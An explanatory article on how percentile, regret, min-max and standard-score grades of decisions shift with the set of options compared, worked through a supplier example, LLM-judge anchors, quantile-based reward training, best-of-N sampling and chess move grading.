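# How relative decision grades change with the set of options compared

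## What a relative decision grade is and how it can shift

A relative decision grade measures how good a chosen option was compared with other options. For example, a grader might report that a manager's choice beat three quarters of the alternatives, or how far it fell short of the best available offer. Artificial intelligence researchers use such grades to score individual actions by software agents and to rank models against each other. The grades can rise or fall when someone adds or removes options from the comparison, even though the decision maker chose the same thing on the same information.

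In an invented example, an AI agent has to pick a backup supplier for a company. Five suppliers have made offers, and a grader scores each offer from 0 to 100 on cost saving and on reliability. An offer's value is the simple average of its two scores.

| Supplier | Cost saving | Reliability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| B | 50 | 76 | 63 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 30 | 60 | 45 |
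| E | 20 | 30 | 25 |

The agent picks B, which is a decent choice but slightly wrong, since A is worth two points more. B beats C, D and E, three of the four other suppliers, so its percentile grade (the share of the other options that the chosen option beats) is 0.75. Now the grader adds five more suppliers, each scoring zero on both counts. B beats eight of the nine others, and its percentile grade rises to 0.89. Neither B nor the agent has changed, but anyone who saw only the two grades would think the second decision was better.

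### Why not grade by the result

A decision's outcome depends partly on luck, so it is an unreliable way to grade the decision. A company can choose a sound supplier whose factory burns down a month later, or a shaky one that delivers on time for years. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, argued that information available only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality, then showed that people follow this rule poorly. They asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, though the physician faced the same odds both times. Across all the matched cases, a good result added 0.70 points. The sample was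 small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a pre-registered replication with 692 online participants, states the same finding in its title.

Results can be evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that someone who knows only that a space shuttle has exploded may reasonably suspect a bad decision, and a long run of results can correct a mistaken view of the odds. The case against grading by result is strongest for a single decision whose odds the grader already knows.

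AI agents can make the same mistake about their own past. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) built 256 artificial tasks, each with two tools whose reliability was recorded in a log. In a scripted earlier run, the better tool failed by chance, and a language model wrote a lesson from that failure. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the full log and chose a tool for the next run. It chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. The effect was much larger when it was unclear from the log whether failures were independent, in which case a recent failure might be evidence of a fault. Five of the eleven models tested showed little or no effect.

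Success rates hide the same problem in evaluations. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) observe in *Instrumenting Failure* that a poor decision in a card game still wins some hands, so a win rate cannot separate sound play from lucky play. They instead score every decision a language model makes against a near-optimal strategy, which a solver can compute because their five games are small enough.

There is no solver for choosing a supplier, and usually no answer key either. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, also had no answer key for a study of insurance claims. Making one would have meant asking experts what they would choose, which is expensive, and the key would have depended on which experts answered. Helzner instead tests how closely an agent's choices, taken together, fit the standard of maximizing expected utility. This is useful for evaluating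 an agent, but it requires many choices and doesn't show whether B was a good pick on this occasion.

To compare a decision with its alternatives, the grader needs only some estimate of which options are better than which. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Move?*, make this comparison for video games, where the final score reflects many choices and a good move may come just before a blunder. Their system, LightAct, returns to a saved moment in a game and tries every available action. After each action, the same frozen model plays on, for at most ten decisions in all. The system repeats this four times and averages the points gained, then places each action on a scale from the worst one tried (0) to the best (1). Four repetitions surely leave some luck in the average, though far less than a single playthrough would. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) also branches out from saved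 states, because ordinary logs record what an agent did but not what the other actions would have led to.

There is another reason to compare options, which would hold even without luck. B's value of 63 is an absolute grade, meaning it depends only on the chosen option and the problem, so it leaves out what the agent passed up. An option worth 63 is a nearly perfect choice when the best one available is worth 65, but a serious mistake when another is worth 95.

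### Who decides what goes into the comparison

The option set is all the options that were open to the decision maker. The reference set is the options the grader actually compares with the chosen one. In LightAct the two sets are the same, because a game has a fixed list of actions. Decisions outside games rarely come with such a list. A company looking for a backup supplier could approach hundreds of firms, split the order, or do without a backup. The grader therefore has to choose which options to include in the reference set, and the grade depends on that choice. When an AI agent makes a decision partway through a long stretch of generated reasoning, the grader may even have to reconstruct what the alternatives were. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) treats this reconstruction as a step that has to come before any independent assessment of the choice.

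In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured how much the reference set can affect rankings of language models. In the kind of test they studied, a judge model (a language model that grades or compares outputs) compares every model's answers with those of one fixed opponent, the anchor, so the reference set has a single member. They tried 22 anchors on the same 750 user requests and compared each resulting ranking with one based on human votes, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings agree completely and is around 0 when they are unrelated. With one judge, the correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the anchor. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model. It beat every opponent on roughly 500 of the requests, and those requests didn't help rank the opponents because they all lost. Changing the anchor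 mattered about as much as changing the judge.

HELM, a large benchmark from Stanford, used to rank language models by a relative grade called mean win rate, which is how often a model beats the other models in the table, averaged over the tests. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) replaced it with the mean score, because the win rate depends on which models are compared and because tiny differences in score can reverse ranks. The mean score is an absolute grade, at least if each answer is scored on its own. But *Judged in Company* (2026) reports that a language model's verdict on one item can depend on the other items in the same prompt.

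### Good choices from bad lists

Decision analysis, the discipline that helps organizations structure difficult choices, separates the quality of the alternatives from how well people choose among them. In *Closing the Decision Quality Gap*, Spetzler, Winter and Meyer (2024) list six requirements of a good decision: creative alternatives, an appropriate frame, clear values, reliable information, sound reasoning and commitment to action. They compare the six to links in a chain, where the weakest link limits the whole, and insist that a decision can be no better than the best alternative considered.

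In one of their stories, a team at a multinational drew up several promising strategies and held back one more, which it thought too crazy for the company's conservative leaders. When the team finally presented it, analysis put its potential value at four times that of any other strategy. A manager who picked the best strategy from the shorter list would have earned a perfect percentile grade for a choice worth about a quarter as much as the one held back. This is a consultants' anecdote, but the arithmetic holds whether or not the case is typical. Alexis Tsoukiàs points out that if every option under consideration is bad, the best of them is still bad. Tsoukiàs also asks who decides which options are considered, and finds that most of the field has had little to offer on the question.

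A relative grade measures only how well an agent chooses from a list of options. An agent that draws up its own list can raise its percentile grade by padding the list with bad options. Spetzler and colleagues warn against several kinds of padding in their advice on making a good list, and the same kinds cause most of the problems with relative grades.

A weak option, like the five worthless suppliers above, is much worse than the options the decision maker seriously considers. A near-duplicate, or clone, differs from another option only in ways that do not matter to the decision. If supplier A also trades under a second name, with the same warehouse and prices, the second name is a near-duplicate.

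A decoy is an option that one of two rivals dominates and the other does not. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Supplier A dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other, because A saves more money and B is more reliable. A supplier slightly below B on both cost saving and reliability, but still more reliable than A, would be a decoy in B's favor. Intention makes no difference to grading, although in everyday use the word "decoy" implies that somebody planted the option to make B look good.

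### Three effects that people confuse

The change in B's grade from 0.75 to 0.89 is a level shift, in which one option's grade changes because the reference set changed. Supplier A's percentile grade is 1.00 both before and after the worthless suppliers are added, so A is still ahead of B. The shift therefore doesn't matter to a grader who only wants to know which of the two is better. It does harm when somebody reads the grade by itself. With a pass mark of 0.80, the agent fails on the shorter list and passes on the longer one.

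An order reversal, in which two options swap places when a third enters or leaves, is more serious. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) rules this out by requiring that the comparison of two options not depend on which other options are present. The percentile grade in the supplier example meets this requirement. A is worth more than B, so A beats B and everything that B beats, whatever other options are present. A level shift therefore does not prove that IIA has failed.

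Other grades fail it on real data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 language models from HELM on high-school world history questions by averaging each model's ranks on accuracy, speed and brevity. Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, and GPT-3.5 moved up to fourth while Claude-3-Opus dropped to fifth. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude-3-Opus's rank on speed but not GPT-3.5's. They found flips of this kind in 44 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

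The remaining effect is that two agents graded over many decisions can switch order even when no two options do. Suppose agent P picks supplier B and agent Q picks supplier A, for percentile grades of 0.75 and 1.00. Both agents also choose a freight carrier from a list of six. P picks the best carrier and gets 1.00. Q picks the second best, which beats four of the other five, and gets 0.80. Q leads with an average of 0.90 to P's 0.875. Adding the five worthless suppliers to the first comparison raises P's grade there to 0.89 but leaves Q's at the maximum of 1.00, so P now leads with an average of 0.94 to Q's 0.90.

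Q still made the better choice of supplier, and P the better choice of carrier. But the extra suppliers shrank the gap between A and B from 0.25 to 0.11, so P's mistake about suppliers now counts for less than Q's mistake about carriers. Checking that added options never put B ahead of A is therefore not enough to show that they leave the ranking of agents unchanged.

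## Percentile grades and the number of weak or strong options

If the reference set has n options, counting the chosen one, and the chosen option beats b of the others, its percentile grade is

g = b / (n − 1)

Supplier B's percentile grade is 3/4 = 0.75. The size of the differences doesn't affect the grade. If A's value rose from 65 to 95, choosing B would become a serious mistake, but B would still get 0.75.

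### How added options change the grade

Suppose the grader adds k options, and the chosen option beats a share h of them. It already beat (n − 1)g options and now beats kh more, out of n − 1 + k others in all. So

new grade = ((n − 1)g + kh) / (n − 1 + k)

With the five worthless suppliers, h is 1 and the formula gives (3 + 5)/9 = 8/9, or 0.89, as found earlier. With four suppliers worth 70 each instead, h is 0 and B's grade falls to 3/8, or 0.375, so the same choice looks worse than a random pick.

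The new grade is a weighted average of the old grade and h, the share of the new options that B beats. It rises if h is above the old grade and falls if h is below it. Lengthening the list doesn't by itself change the grade. If the grader adds four suppliers and B beats three of them, the grade stays at 6/8 = 0.75.

Short lists are the easiest to distort. One worthless supplier lifts B from 0.75 to 0.80, while on a list where B beats 75 of 100 others, the same addition lifts it only to 0.752. To raise a grade from g to a target t with weak options alone takes

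k = (n − 1)(t − g) / (1 − t)

of them. For B, that means six worthless suppliers to reach 0.90 and 96 to reach 0.99. No number of them will bring B to 1.00, because A still beats it.

Leaving out an option can change a grade more than padding the list can. If the grader has never heard of A, B beats all three remaining rivals and gets a perfect grade. If the grader leaves out E instead, B's grade falls to 2/3. This can happen without anyone gaming the comparison, since a grader who assembles the list by hand can easily miss a supplier.

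### Two options keep their order, but two agents may not

As the supplier example showed, two options with a single value each cannot swap places on percentile grades when other options enter or leave. If A has a higher value than B, A's grade is higher by at least 1/(n − 1) in any reference set that contains both. This requires the grader to use the same reference set for both options, and it no longer holds when several criteria each produce their own ranking.

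Adding suppliers can widen or narrow the gap between A's and B's grades. Adding five worthless suppliers cuts A's lead from 0.25 to 0.11, but adding five worth 64 instead would widen it to 0.67, because A beats all of them and B beats none.

The shrinking gap let agent P, who picked supplier B and the best of six freight carriers, overtake agent Q, who picked supplier A and the second-best carrier.

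Q's one-place lead on suppliers is worth 1/(4 + k) after k worthless suppliers join the list, and P's one-place lead on carriers is worth 1/5. Adding one worthless supplier therefore produces a tie, and adding two is enough to put P ahead. Strong options can have the same effect. With four suppliers better than A on the list, A gets 0.50 and B gets 0.375, and P leads Q by 0.6875 to 0.65.

An average of percentile grades therefore gives more weight to mistakes on short lists. Falling one place lowers the grade by a full point when there are two options and by a hundredth of a point when there are 101. Padding both lists with the same number of weak options would leave Q ahead in this example, but only because the agents are one place apart on each list, so padding doesn't solve the problem in general. If one mistake matters more than another, the grader has to set explicit weights, since the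 lengths of the lists are unlikely to match the importance of the decisions.

### More options or different options

A company that could approach hundreds of suppliers will probably compare B with a sample of them. Let p be the share of all the possible rivals that B beats. If the grader draws m rivals independently from that population, B's grade is p on average, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of

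√(p(1 − p)/m)

At p = 0.75 the standard error is 0.137 with ten rivals and 0.043 with 100. Ten is too few for most purposes, because nearly half of all samples of ten would give B a grade of 0.6 or lower, or 0.9 or higher. If one option beats 80% of the population and another beats 75%, grading each against its own ten rivals would also put them in the wrong order about 29% of the time. With the same ten rivals for both, the two options could tie, but the weaker one could not get the higher grade.

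The formula covers one option at a time. A grader who wants to grade many options against one sample needs every grade to be close to its true value at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a guarantee of this kind. The chance that the sample percentile is off by more than ε anywhere on the scale is at most

2 exp(−2mε²)

Setting this to 5% with ε = 0.1 gives m = ln(40)/0.02, or 185 rivals after rounding up. Staying within 0.05 takes 738. For a single option, roughly 96 rivals are enough to stay within 0.1 at the same confidence, even in the worst case of p = 0.5. The bound holds for any distribution of values. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved the first version in 1956, and Pascal Massart found the best possible constant in 1990. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) removed a remaining restriction on the one-sided version,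 which bounds errors in one direction only.

All of this assumes the rivals come from one fixed population. Suppose worthless shell companies register in the supplier directory until they make up half of it. B now beats 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875 of the entries. With 10,000 draws the standard error is about 0.003, so the grader will report a figure very close to 0.875, and drawing more suppliers won't bring the grade back to 0.75.

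The size and composition of a set of options often change together, so their effects are easy to confuse. Adding the five worthless suppliers doubled the original list, but B's grade rose because they were worthless. A percentile should therefore come with a description of where the other options came from. The same supplier can be both "better than 75% of the firms that made an offer" and "better than 87.5% of the firms in the directory".

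### Percentiles as rewards for language models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores each response to a prompt. Reward models typically learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so a score of 3 can mean different things on different prompts. Percentiles put the scores for every prompt on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) introduces QRPO, a training method based on this idea. Before training starts, the original language model generates reference responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The quantile reward of any other response is the share of these reference responses that score no higher. This is a percentile grade, except that ties count as wins.

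Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre had a mathematical reason for using percentiles. This kind of training aims for a model that earns high rewards without moving too far from the original, and a number β sets how close it has to stay. The ideal model multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Z is the average of exp(reward/β) over everything the original model might write. With raw rewards, a few extremely good responses dominate this average. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 0.1, they calculate that a reasonable estimate of Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples per prompt.

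Using percentiles removes the need to estimate Z. If scores vary continuously, the percentiles of the original model's own responses are by definition spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so Z is always β(exp(1/β) − 1). The remaining error comes from estimating the percentile, which has the same standard error as B's grade above.

QRPO depends on the level of each grade as well as the order of the grades. At the start of training, it makes a response more likely only if the response's quantile reward is above β ln Z, which is about 0.77 when β = 0.1. A response with a grade of 0.75 would therefore become less likely, but the same response would become more likely if weaker reference responses raised its grade to 0.89.

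In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, performance improved steadily with more reference responses when the training responses came from the original model. When a stronger model produced the training responses, one or three reference responses worked nearly as well as many. The proposed explanation is that the stronger model's responses lie in the thin upper tail of the reference scores, where extra samples add little information.

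QRPO also did well against other training methods with very few reference responses. With one per prompt, the Llama model trained with QRPO scored 50.6% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, corrected for response length, while the best of three competing methods scored 49.2%. On a second training set, with three reference responses per prompt, the scores were 49.8% and 47.0%. The advantage mostly disappeared with a Mistral model. QRPO scored 44.4% and the best competitor 44.0% on the first training set, and they tied on the second.

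With a single reference response, every quantile reward is either 0 or 1. Such a crude grade can still work, probably because training averages over thousands of prompts, so many of the errors cancel out. Someone who reads the grade of a single decision doesn't have this averaging to reduce the error.

*RRC* (2026) describes a related method that rewards responses by comparing them with a set of anchor responses. Eight or 16 anchors gave substantial gains, but with 256 the results levelled off or got slightly worse. Sampling error can explain the levelling off but not the decline. At p = 0.75, going from 16 anchors to 256 cuts the standard error from 0.108 to 0.027, so most of the possible improvement comes well before 256 anchors. Adding anchors also doesn't correct the reward model's consistent mistakes.

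### Very good options are hard to grade

A small reference set is especially poor at separating good options from excellent ones. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) grades responses against 30 reference responses per prompt. A response that beats 99% of what the original model writes has a 0.99³⁰, or 74%, chance of beating all 30. If it does, it gets the same perfect grade as a response that beats everything. Getting that chance below 5% would take 299 reference responses.

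They also found that converting the percentile to a reward along a curve increases errors. A plain percentile is right on average, whatever the size of the bank. Their method, when set to improve the best of four attempts, uses a curve that is steepest near the top. For a response at the 90th percentile, the reward's standard deviation is 18% of its full range, compared with 5.5% for the plain percentile. The reward is also too high by an average of 4% of its range, because the curve magnifies upward errors more than downward ones.

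Reusing one bank throughout training makes the error consistent. If the 30 reference responses to a prompt are poor, every response to that prompt gets too high a grade at every step, and more training won't average this out. A fresh bank at each step would avoid the problem, but it would require generating and scoring new reference responses each time.

Training can also make a good reference set obsolete. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre acknowledge that quantile rewards become less informative once a model has improved far beyond the one that wrote the reference responses. The reference responses are then weak options, and nearly every new response beats nearly all of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the opposite problem when they used o3 as the anchor, because every other model lost to it on hundreds of requests. For QRPO, Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference model as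 training goes on. This makes the grades informative again, but a grade of 0.90 before the update no longer means the same as 0.90 after it.

### Ranks that allow for the size of the pool

The best of five suppliers gets a percentile grade of 1.00. That grade is reasonable if those five are the only suppliers. If they are a random sample of a larger market, the best of them probably isn't the best in the market, so 1.00 is too high an estimate of its percentile there.

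*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) uses a grade that allows for this, called the normalized reward rank. A response with rank r from the bottom in a pool of M responses gets the grade r/(M + 1). The denominator is M + 1 because M random draws divide the scale from 0 to 1 into M + 1 gaps, which are equal on average. The response with rank r has r of these gaps below it, so its true percentile is r/(M + 1) on average.

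Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR*, use a compromise between the two, (r − ½)/n, to grade each response within the group that a model produced for the same question. The three formulas give these grades to suppliers A and B:

| Formula | A, five suppliers | A, ten suppliers | B, five suppliers | B, ten suppliers |
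|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile grade, (r − 1)/(n − 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Mid-rank, (r − ½)/n | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Normalized rank, r/(n + 1) | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

None of them protects against the five worthless suppliers. The last two even raise A's grade, because they count beating five worthless firms as further evidence that A is one of the best in the market. The correction is valid only for random samples, and a deliberately padded set of suppliers isn't random.

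Chen and colleagues then convert the mid-rank into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The best response can get at most 1.53 in a group of eight and at most 2.89 in a group of 256. This limit keeps one extremely high score from dominating the training step, but it also makes the largest possible reward depend on how many responses the developer generates.

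Jacobson and colleagues use their rank to study best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the best. They used 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt collection, each with 100 prompts and a pool of 960 scored responses per prompt. The best of N responses drawn at random from such a pool has an average normalized rank of exactly N/(N + 1), whatever the size of the pool.

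This follows from the same argument about gaps. The N drawn responses leave M − N others, which fall into N + 1 gaps of equal average size. On average, then, (M − N)/(N + 1) responses rank above the best one drawn. Its average rank is

M − (M − N)/(N + 1) = N(M + 1)/(N + 1)

and dividing by M + 1 leaves N/(N + 1). For the best of four, this is 0.80 with a pool of nine or a pool of 960. The ordinary percentile grade would average 0.875 with the pool of nine and 0.801 with the pool of 960. It is higher in the small pool because the winner has already beaten the three responses drawn with it, and these make up a large part of the comparison. Tied scores lower the average normalized rank slightly, by about 0.001 at most when N is 80 or more.

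A system answering a real user has only the N responses it just wrote, not a pool of 960. The best of them always has a percentile grade of 1.00 within that batch, so the grade cannot help the system decide whether to write more. Jacobson and colleagues instead fit a curve to the better half of the batch's scores and correct the resulting percentile using other prompts. The typical error was 0.053 with 15 responses and 0.005 with 240.

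The result N/(N + 1) also shows that a percentile is a poor measure of absolute quality. The best of four responses averages 0.80 for both weak and strong language models, because each model's responses are ranked against its own. Jacobson and colleagues note that for mathematics and programming, where scores are comparable across prompts, a developer can optimize average accuracy directly instead of the percentile.

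## Grades measured from the best, the worst or the average option

A percentile grade counts how many options the chosen one beats, but not by how much. Three other common grades use the values themselves. If v is the value of the chosen option, then

regret = v_best − v

min-max grade = (v − v_worst) / (v_best − v_worst)

standard score = (v − mean) / standard deviation

The best and worst values, the mean and the standard deviation all come from the reference set, which includes the chosen option. Regret is 0 for the best choice and grows with the size of the mistake. The min-max grade runs from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. The standard score is positive for options above the average and negative for those below it.

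Supplier B is worth 63 and the best supplier, A, is worth 65, so B's regret is 2. The worst supplier is worth 25, which gives B a min-max grade of 38/40, or 0.95. The five offers have a mean of 49.6 and a standard deviation of 14.4, so B's standard score is 0.93.

| Reference set | B's regret | B's min-max grade | B's standard score | A's standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five original suppliers | 2 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
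| One supplier worth 0 added | 2 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| Five suppliers worth 0 added | 2 | 0.97 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| One supplier worth 95 added | 32 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Only A and B | 2 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

A ranks ahead of B on all three grades in every row, because a more valuable option always gets a better grade within a fixed reference set. The three grades change in different ways from row to row.

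### Which options can move each grade

Regret changes only when the best option changes, so adding weak options does not affect it. A new supplier worth 95 raises B's regret from 2 to 32, but it also raises A's from 0 to 30, so the gap between them stays at 2. If several agents face the same decisions, ranking them by average regret therefore gives the same order as ranking them by average value. Adding worthless suppliers to the list made agents P and Q swap places on percentile grades, but it cannot make them swap places on regret. This holds only if the grader measures both agents against the same best option.

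The min-max grade also depends on the worst option. Adding one worthless supplier raises B's grade to 0.97, but adding four more has no further effect because the worst value is still 0. Removing weak options can distort the grade more. Without C, D and E, B is the worse of two suppliers and gets 0, although it is still only two points behind A.

Adding an option can also reverse the order of agents on min-max grades. P picked supplier B and the best freight carrier, while Q picked supplier A and the second-best carrier. If the carriers' values range from 20 to 80 and the second best is worth 78, each agent has lost two points in total, so they tie on regret. Q's average min-max grade is 0.983 and P's is 0.975. Adding one worthless supplier to the options raises P's average to 0.985, above Q's.

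The standard score depends on every option, often in ways that are hard to predict. Adding a worthless supplier lowers the mean from 49.6 to 41.3, which would by itself raise the scores of both A and B. It also raises the standard deviation from 14.4 to 22.7, which moves every score closer to zero. Together, these changes raise B's score slightly and lower A's slightly. Adding a second worthless supplier then raises A's score to 1.16, above its original value.

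If the reference set has n options and the grader adds one that lies d standard deviations below their mean, an option with standard score z gets

new score = ((n + 1)z + d) / √(n(n + 1 + d²))

If the added option lies d standard deviations below the original mean, an above-average option with an original score of z gets its highest new score when d = 1/z. For B, the best addition is a supplier worth about 34, which raises B's score to 1.11. A mediocre supplier therefore improves B's grade more than a worthless one. As d grows, the scores of all the original options approach 1/√n, or 0.45 when there are five of them, so one extreme outlier can make the others look almost equally good.

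Standard scores are convenient when the units of the original values mean little. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) use them in *EmoReward* as a training signal for video generation and point out that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the scores. Multiplying every value by ten also leaves standard scores and min-max grades unchanged, but it multiplies regret by ten.

### What regret requires

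Adding up regret across decisions makes sense only if a point is worth the same in each. P and Q tied because two points lost on suppliers counted as much as two points lost on carriers. If the supplier contract is worth a hundred times as much as the freight contract, it is wrong to score both decisions from 0 to 100, and the grader should probably measure regret in money.

Often there is no natural unit for measuring outcomes, so someone has to build one. *Agents' Last Doubt* does this for agents that use software tools. It scores the outcome of each action as task success minus a weighted penalty for the interaction and another for critical errors, such as an irreversible action without authorization. Setting the weights requires judging how many extra questions to a user are as bad as one unauthorized action, but the scores then show how much better one action is than another. A controller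 that chooses between actions is trained to separate their predicted values by the full gap in their observed values, so it is penalized more for confusing a very good action with a very bad one than for confusing two similar ones.

To measure regret, the grader must also have found the best option. If the grader adds more options and leaves the existing ones and their values unchanged, measured regret can only rise or stay the same. Suppose the values of all possible suppliers are spread evenly between 0 and 100. B's average regret would be 19 against four randomly drawn rivals, 27 against nine and 36 against 99. Its percentile grade would average 0.63 in all three cases. Two agents' regrets are therefore not comparable if the grader searched harder for alternatives to one agent's choices than to the other's.

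In some tasks a program can calculate the best possible result. *CalBench* (2026) has agents coordinate meetings without seeing each other's private calendars, then compares their results with an optimum computed by a program that has full information.

Errors in the estimated values also raise measured regret. Suppose five suppliers are equally good, but the grader's estimates of their values have independent errors with a standard deviation of five points. The highest of the five estimates is 5.8 points too high on average. An agent that picks any of the suppliers without seeing these estimates therefore has an average measured regret of 5.8, although no other supplier was better. With 100 equally good suppliers, the average rises to 12.5.

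*Agents' Last Doubt* has a version of this problem because it runs each action only once from each of its 1,036 decision points. The action with the best single result may not be the best on average. An action that is usually slightly better but occasionally disastrous will win most single comparisons, so training on the winners can teach a controller to prefer it. Repeating the runs and averaging the results would reduce the problem but take more compute.

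### Regret in chess

Programs that analyze and play chess, called engines, have made regret a routine way to grade moves. An engine evaluates a position in centipawns, with 100 centipawns roughly equal to the value of a pawn. A move's centipawn loss is the evaluation after the engine's best move minus the evaluation after the move played. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) gives an example in which Black's move lost 19 centipawns. It also notes that the engine's choice is not necessarily the best possible move.

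Centipawns are a poor common scale for mistakes. Losing 300 of them in a level position can cost a player the game, but with an overwhelming lead it hardly matters. *Game Intelligence* (2023) calls this the main weakness of such measures. Lichess, a chess website, addresses it by converting evaluations into chances of winning, using a curve based on real games. Its formula simplifies to

Win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

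By this formula, two moves that each lose 300 centipawns can reduce a player's chance of winning by different amounts. A drop from 0 to −300 lowers the chance from 50% to 25%, while a drop from +1,000 to +700 lowers it from 97.5% to 92.9%. Lichess converts the loss in winning chances into an accuracy score, which is about 31% for the first move and 81% for the second.

Research on language models also uses this approach. *LLM CHESS* (2025), which tests how well these models play, and *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), which tests their chess commentary, both call a move an inaccuracy, a mistake or a blunder at losses of about 10, 20 and 30 percentage points. Both papers attribute these cut-offs to Lichess. A 300-centipawn loss in a level position counts as a mistake on this scale, although Lichess describes it as a major blunder. Checkmate has no value in pawns, so *LLM CHESS* counts any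 forced mate as 1,000 centipawns.

In chess, a deeper search revises the values of the legal moves, so measured regret can fall as well as rise. Unlike search in the supplier example, it doesn't add options, because all the legal moves are known from the start.

In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko calculated how far the moves of 14 champions fell short of an engine's preferred moves in world championship matches played between 1886 and 2006. They repeated the analysis at different search depths. At shallow depths, searching further tended to lower the champions' average loss, because the engine chose better moves itself and less often marked down good moves by the champions. At greater depths the average loss could rise again, because engines tend to give winning positions higher evaluations the deeper they search, which makes missing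 the best move look like a bigger mistake.

The ranking of the players was much more stable than their scores. José Raúl Capablanca had the lowest average loss in 95% of the tests that Guid and Bratko ran on random samples of 500 positions at various depths. With three stronger engines, Capablanca also ranked ahead of Max Euwe, and Euwe ahead of Wilhelm Steinitz, at every depth. Players with similar scores were harder to separate. Anatoly Karpov ranked above Garry Kasparov at every depth with the engine Crafty, but Kasparov ranked higher with Rybka 3. An average loss is therefore useful for comparing players under one engine at one depth, but it doesn't measure how many pawns a player really gave away per move.

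Agents who face different decisions can have different average regrets even if they are equally skilled, so a shared scale and a good engine are not always enough to compare their skill. Capablanca's result is an example, because he tended to play simpler positions, in which good moves are easier to find. Lichess similarly warns that accuracy scores are high in lopsided games, where most moves barely change the winning chances.

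Sometimes the move played gets a higher evaluation than the supposed best move. *Zugwise* (2026), a system that reads handwritten records of chess games, runs one search over all moves and another restricted to a candidate move. Because both searches are limited, the restricted one can give a higher evaluation. Regret would then be negative, which is impossible if the best move really is the best, so *Zugwise* sets it to 0, though this doesn't find the true best move.

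### Min-max grades hide the size of the stakes

LightAct, the video-game system by Yang and colleagues, uses min-max grades instead of raw regret. It estimates each action's value from short trial continuations, then rescales these values from 0 to 1 separately for each saved moment.

Yang and colleagues applied this to 1,024 saved states from 2048, a puzzle game about merging numbered tiles, and used the grades as rewards to train three models. They then tested the models on 170 tasks in 34 games. Average progress towards the tasks' goals rose from 13.3% to 36.9% for the 2-billion-parameter model, from 11.3% to 40.5% for the 4-billion model, and from 28.8% to 41.8% for the 9-billion model. Training on decisions from one game thus produced large gains, but the experiments don't show that min-max grades are better than raw points. They varied the training algorithm, the source game and the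 way of collecting states, but always used min-max rewards.

In one state, moving the tiles left or right earned 24 points immediately. After ten decisions, moving right had gained 144 points on average and moving left 67. The reward was 1.000 for moving right and 0.330 for moving left, which implies that the worst action gained about 29 points. If every gain had been a tenth as large, the rewards would have been the same. The worst available action gets a reward of 0 whether it gains 115 points less than the best action or 11.5 points less.

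Weighting states equally can be useful in training, because a few high-scoring states would otherwise dominate, but it also gives trivial decisions as much influence as important ones. If the best action gains only one point more than the others, it still gets 1 and the others get 0. If all the actions tie exactly, they all get 0. When several actions are about equally good, the min-max grade can stretch a chance difference between them over the whole scale.

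Regret, by contrast, would count the 115-point mistake ten times as much, which is right only if points matter equally at every stage and in every game. LightAct's choice is therefore reasonable for games whose points have no common meaning, but less so for business decisions with known costs.

### Deals graded between the best and the worst

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) applies min-max grading to AI agents that negotiate for a user. In its two tasks, the agent either arranges a meeting with another person's agent or buys a product from a seller's agent. The reference set is the zone of possible agreement, negotiation theorists' term for the outcomes both sides could accept. For meetings, it is the times when both people are free, and for purchases, it is the range from the lowest price the seller would take to the highest the buyer would pay.

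Microsoft calls its grade outcome optimality. The outcome in this zone that is best for the user scores 1, and the one that is best for the other side scores 0. For a purchase, the formula is

outcome optimality = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a deal at $90 scores 0.25.

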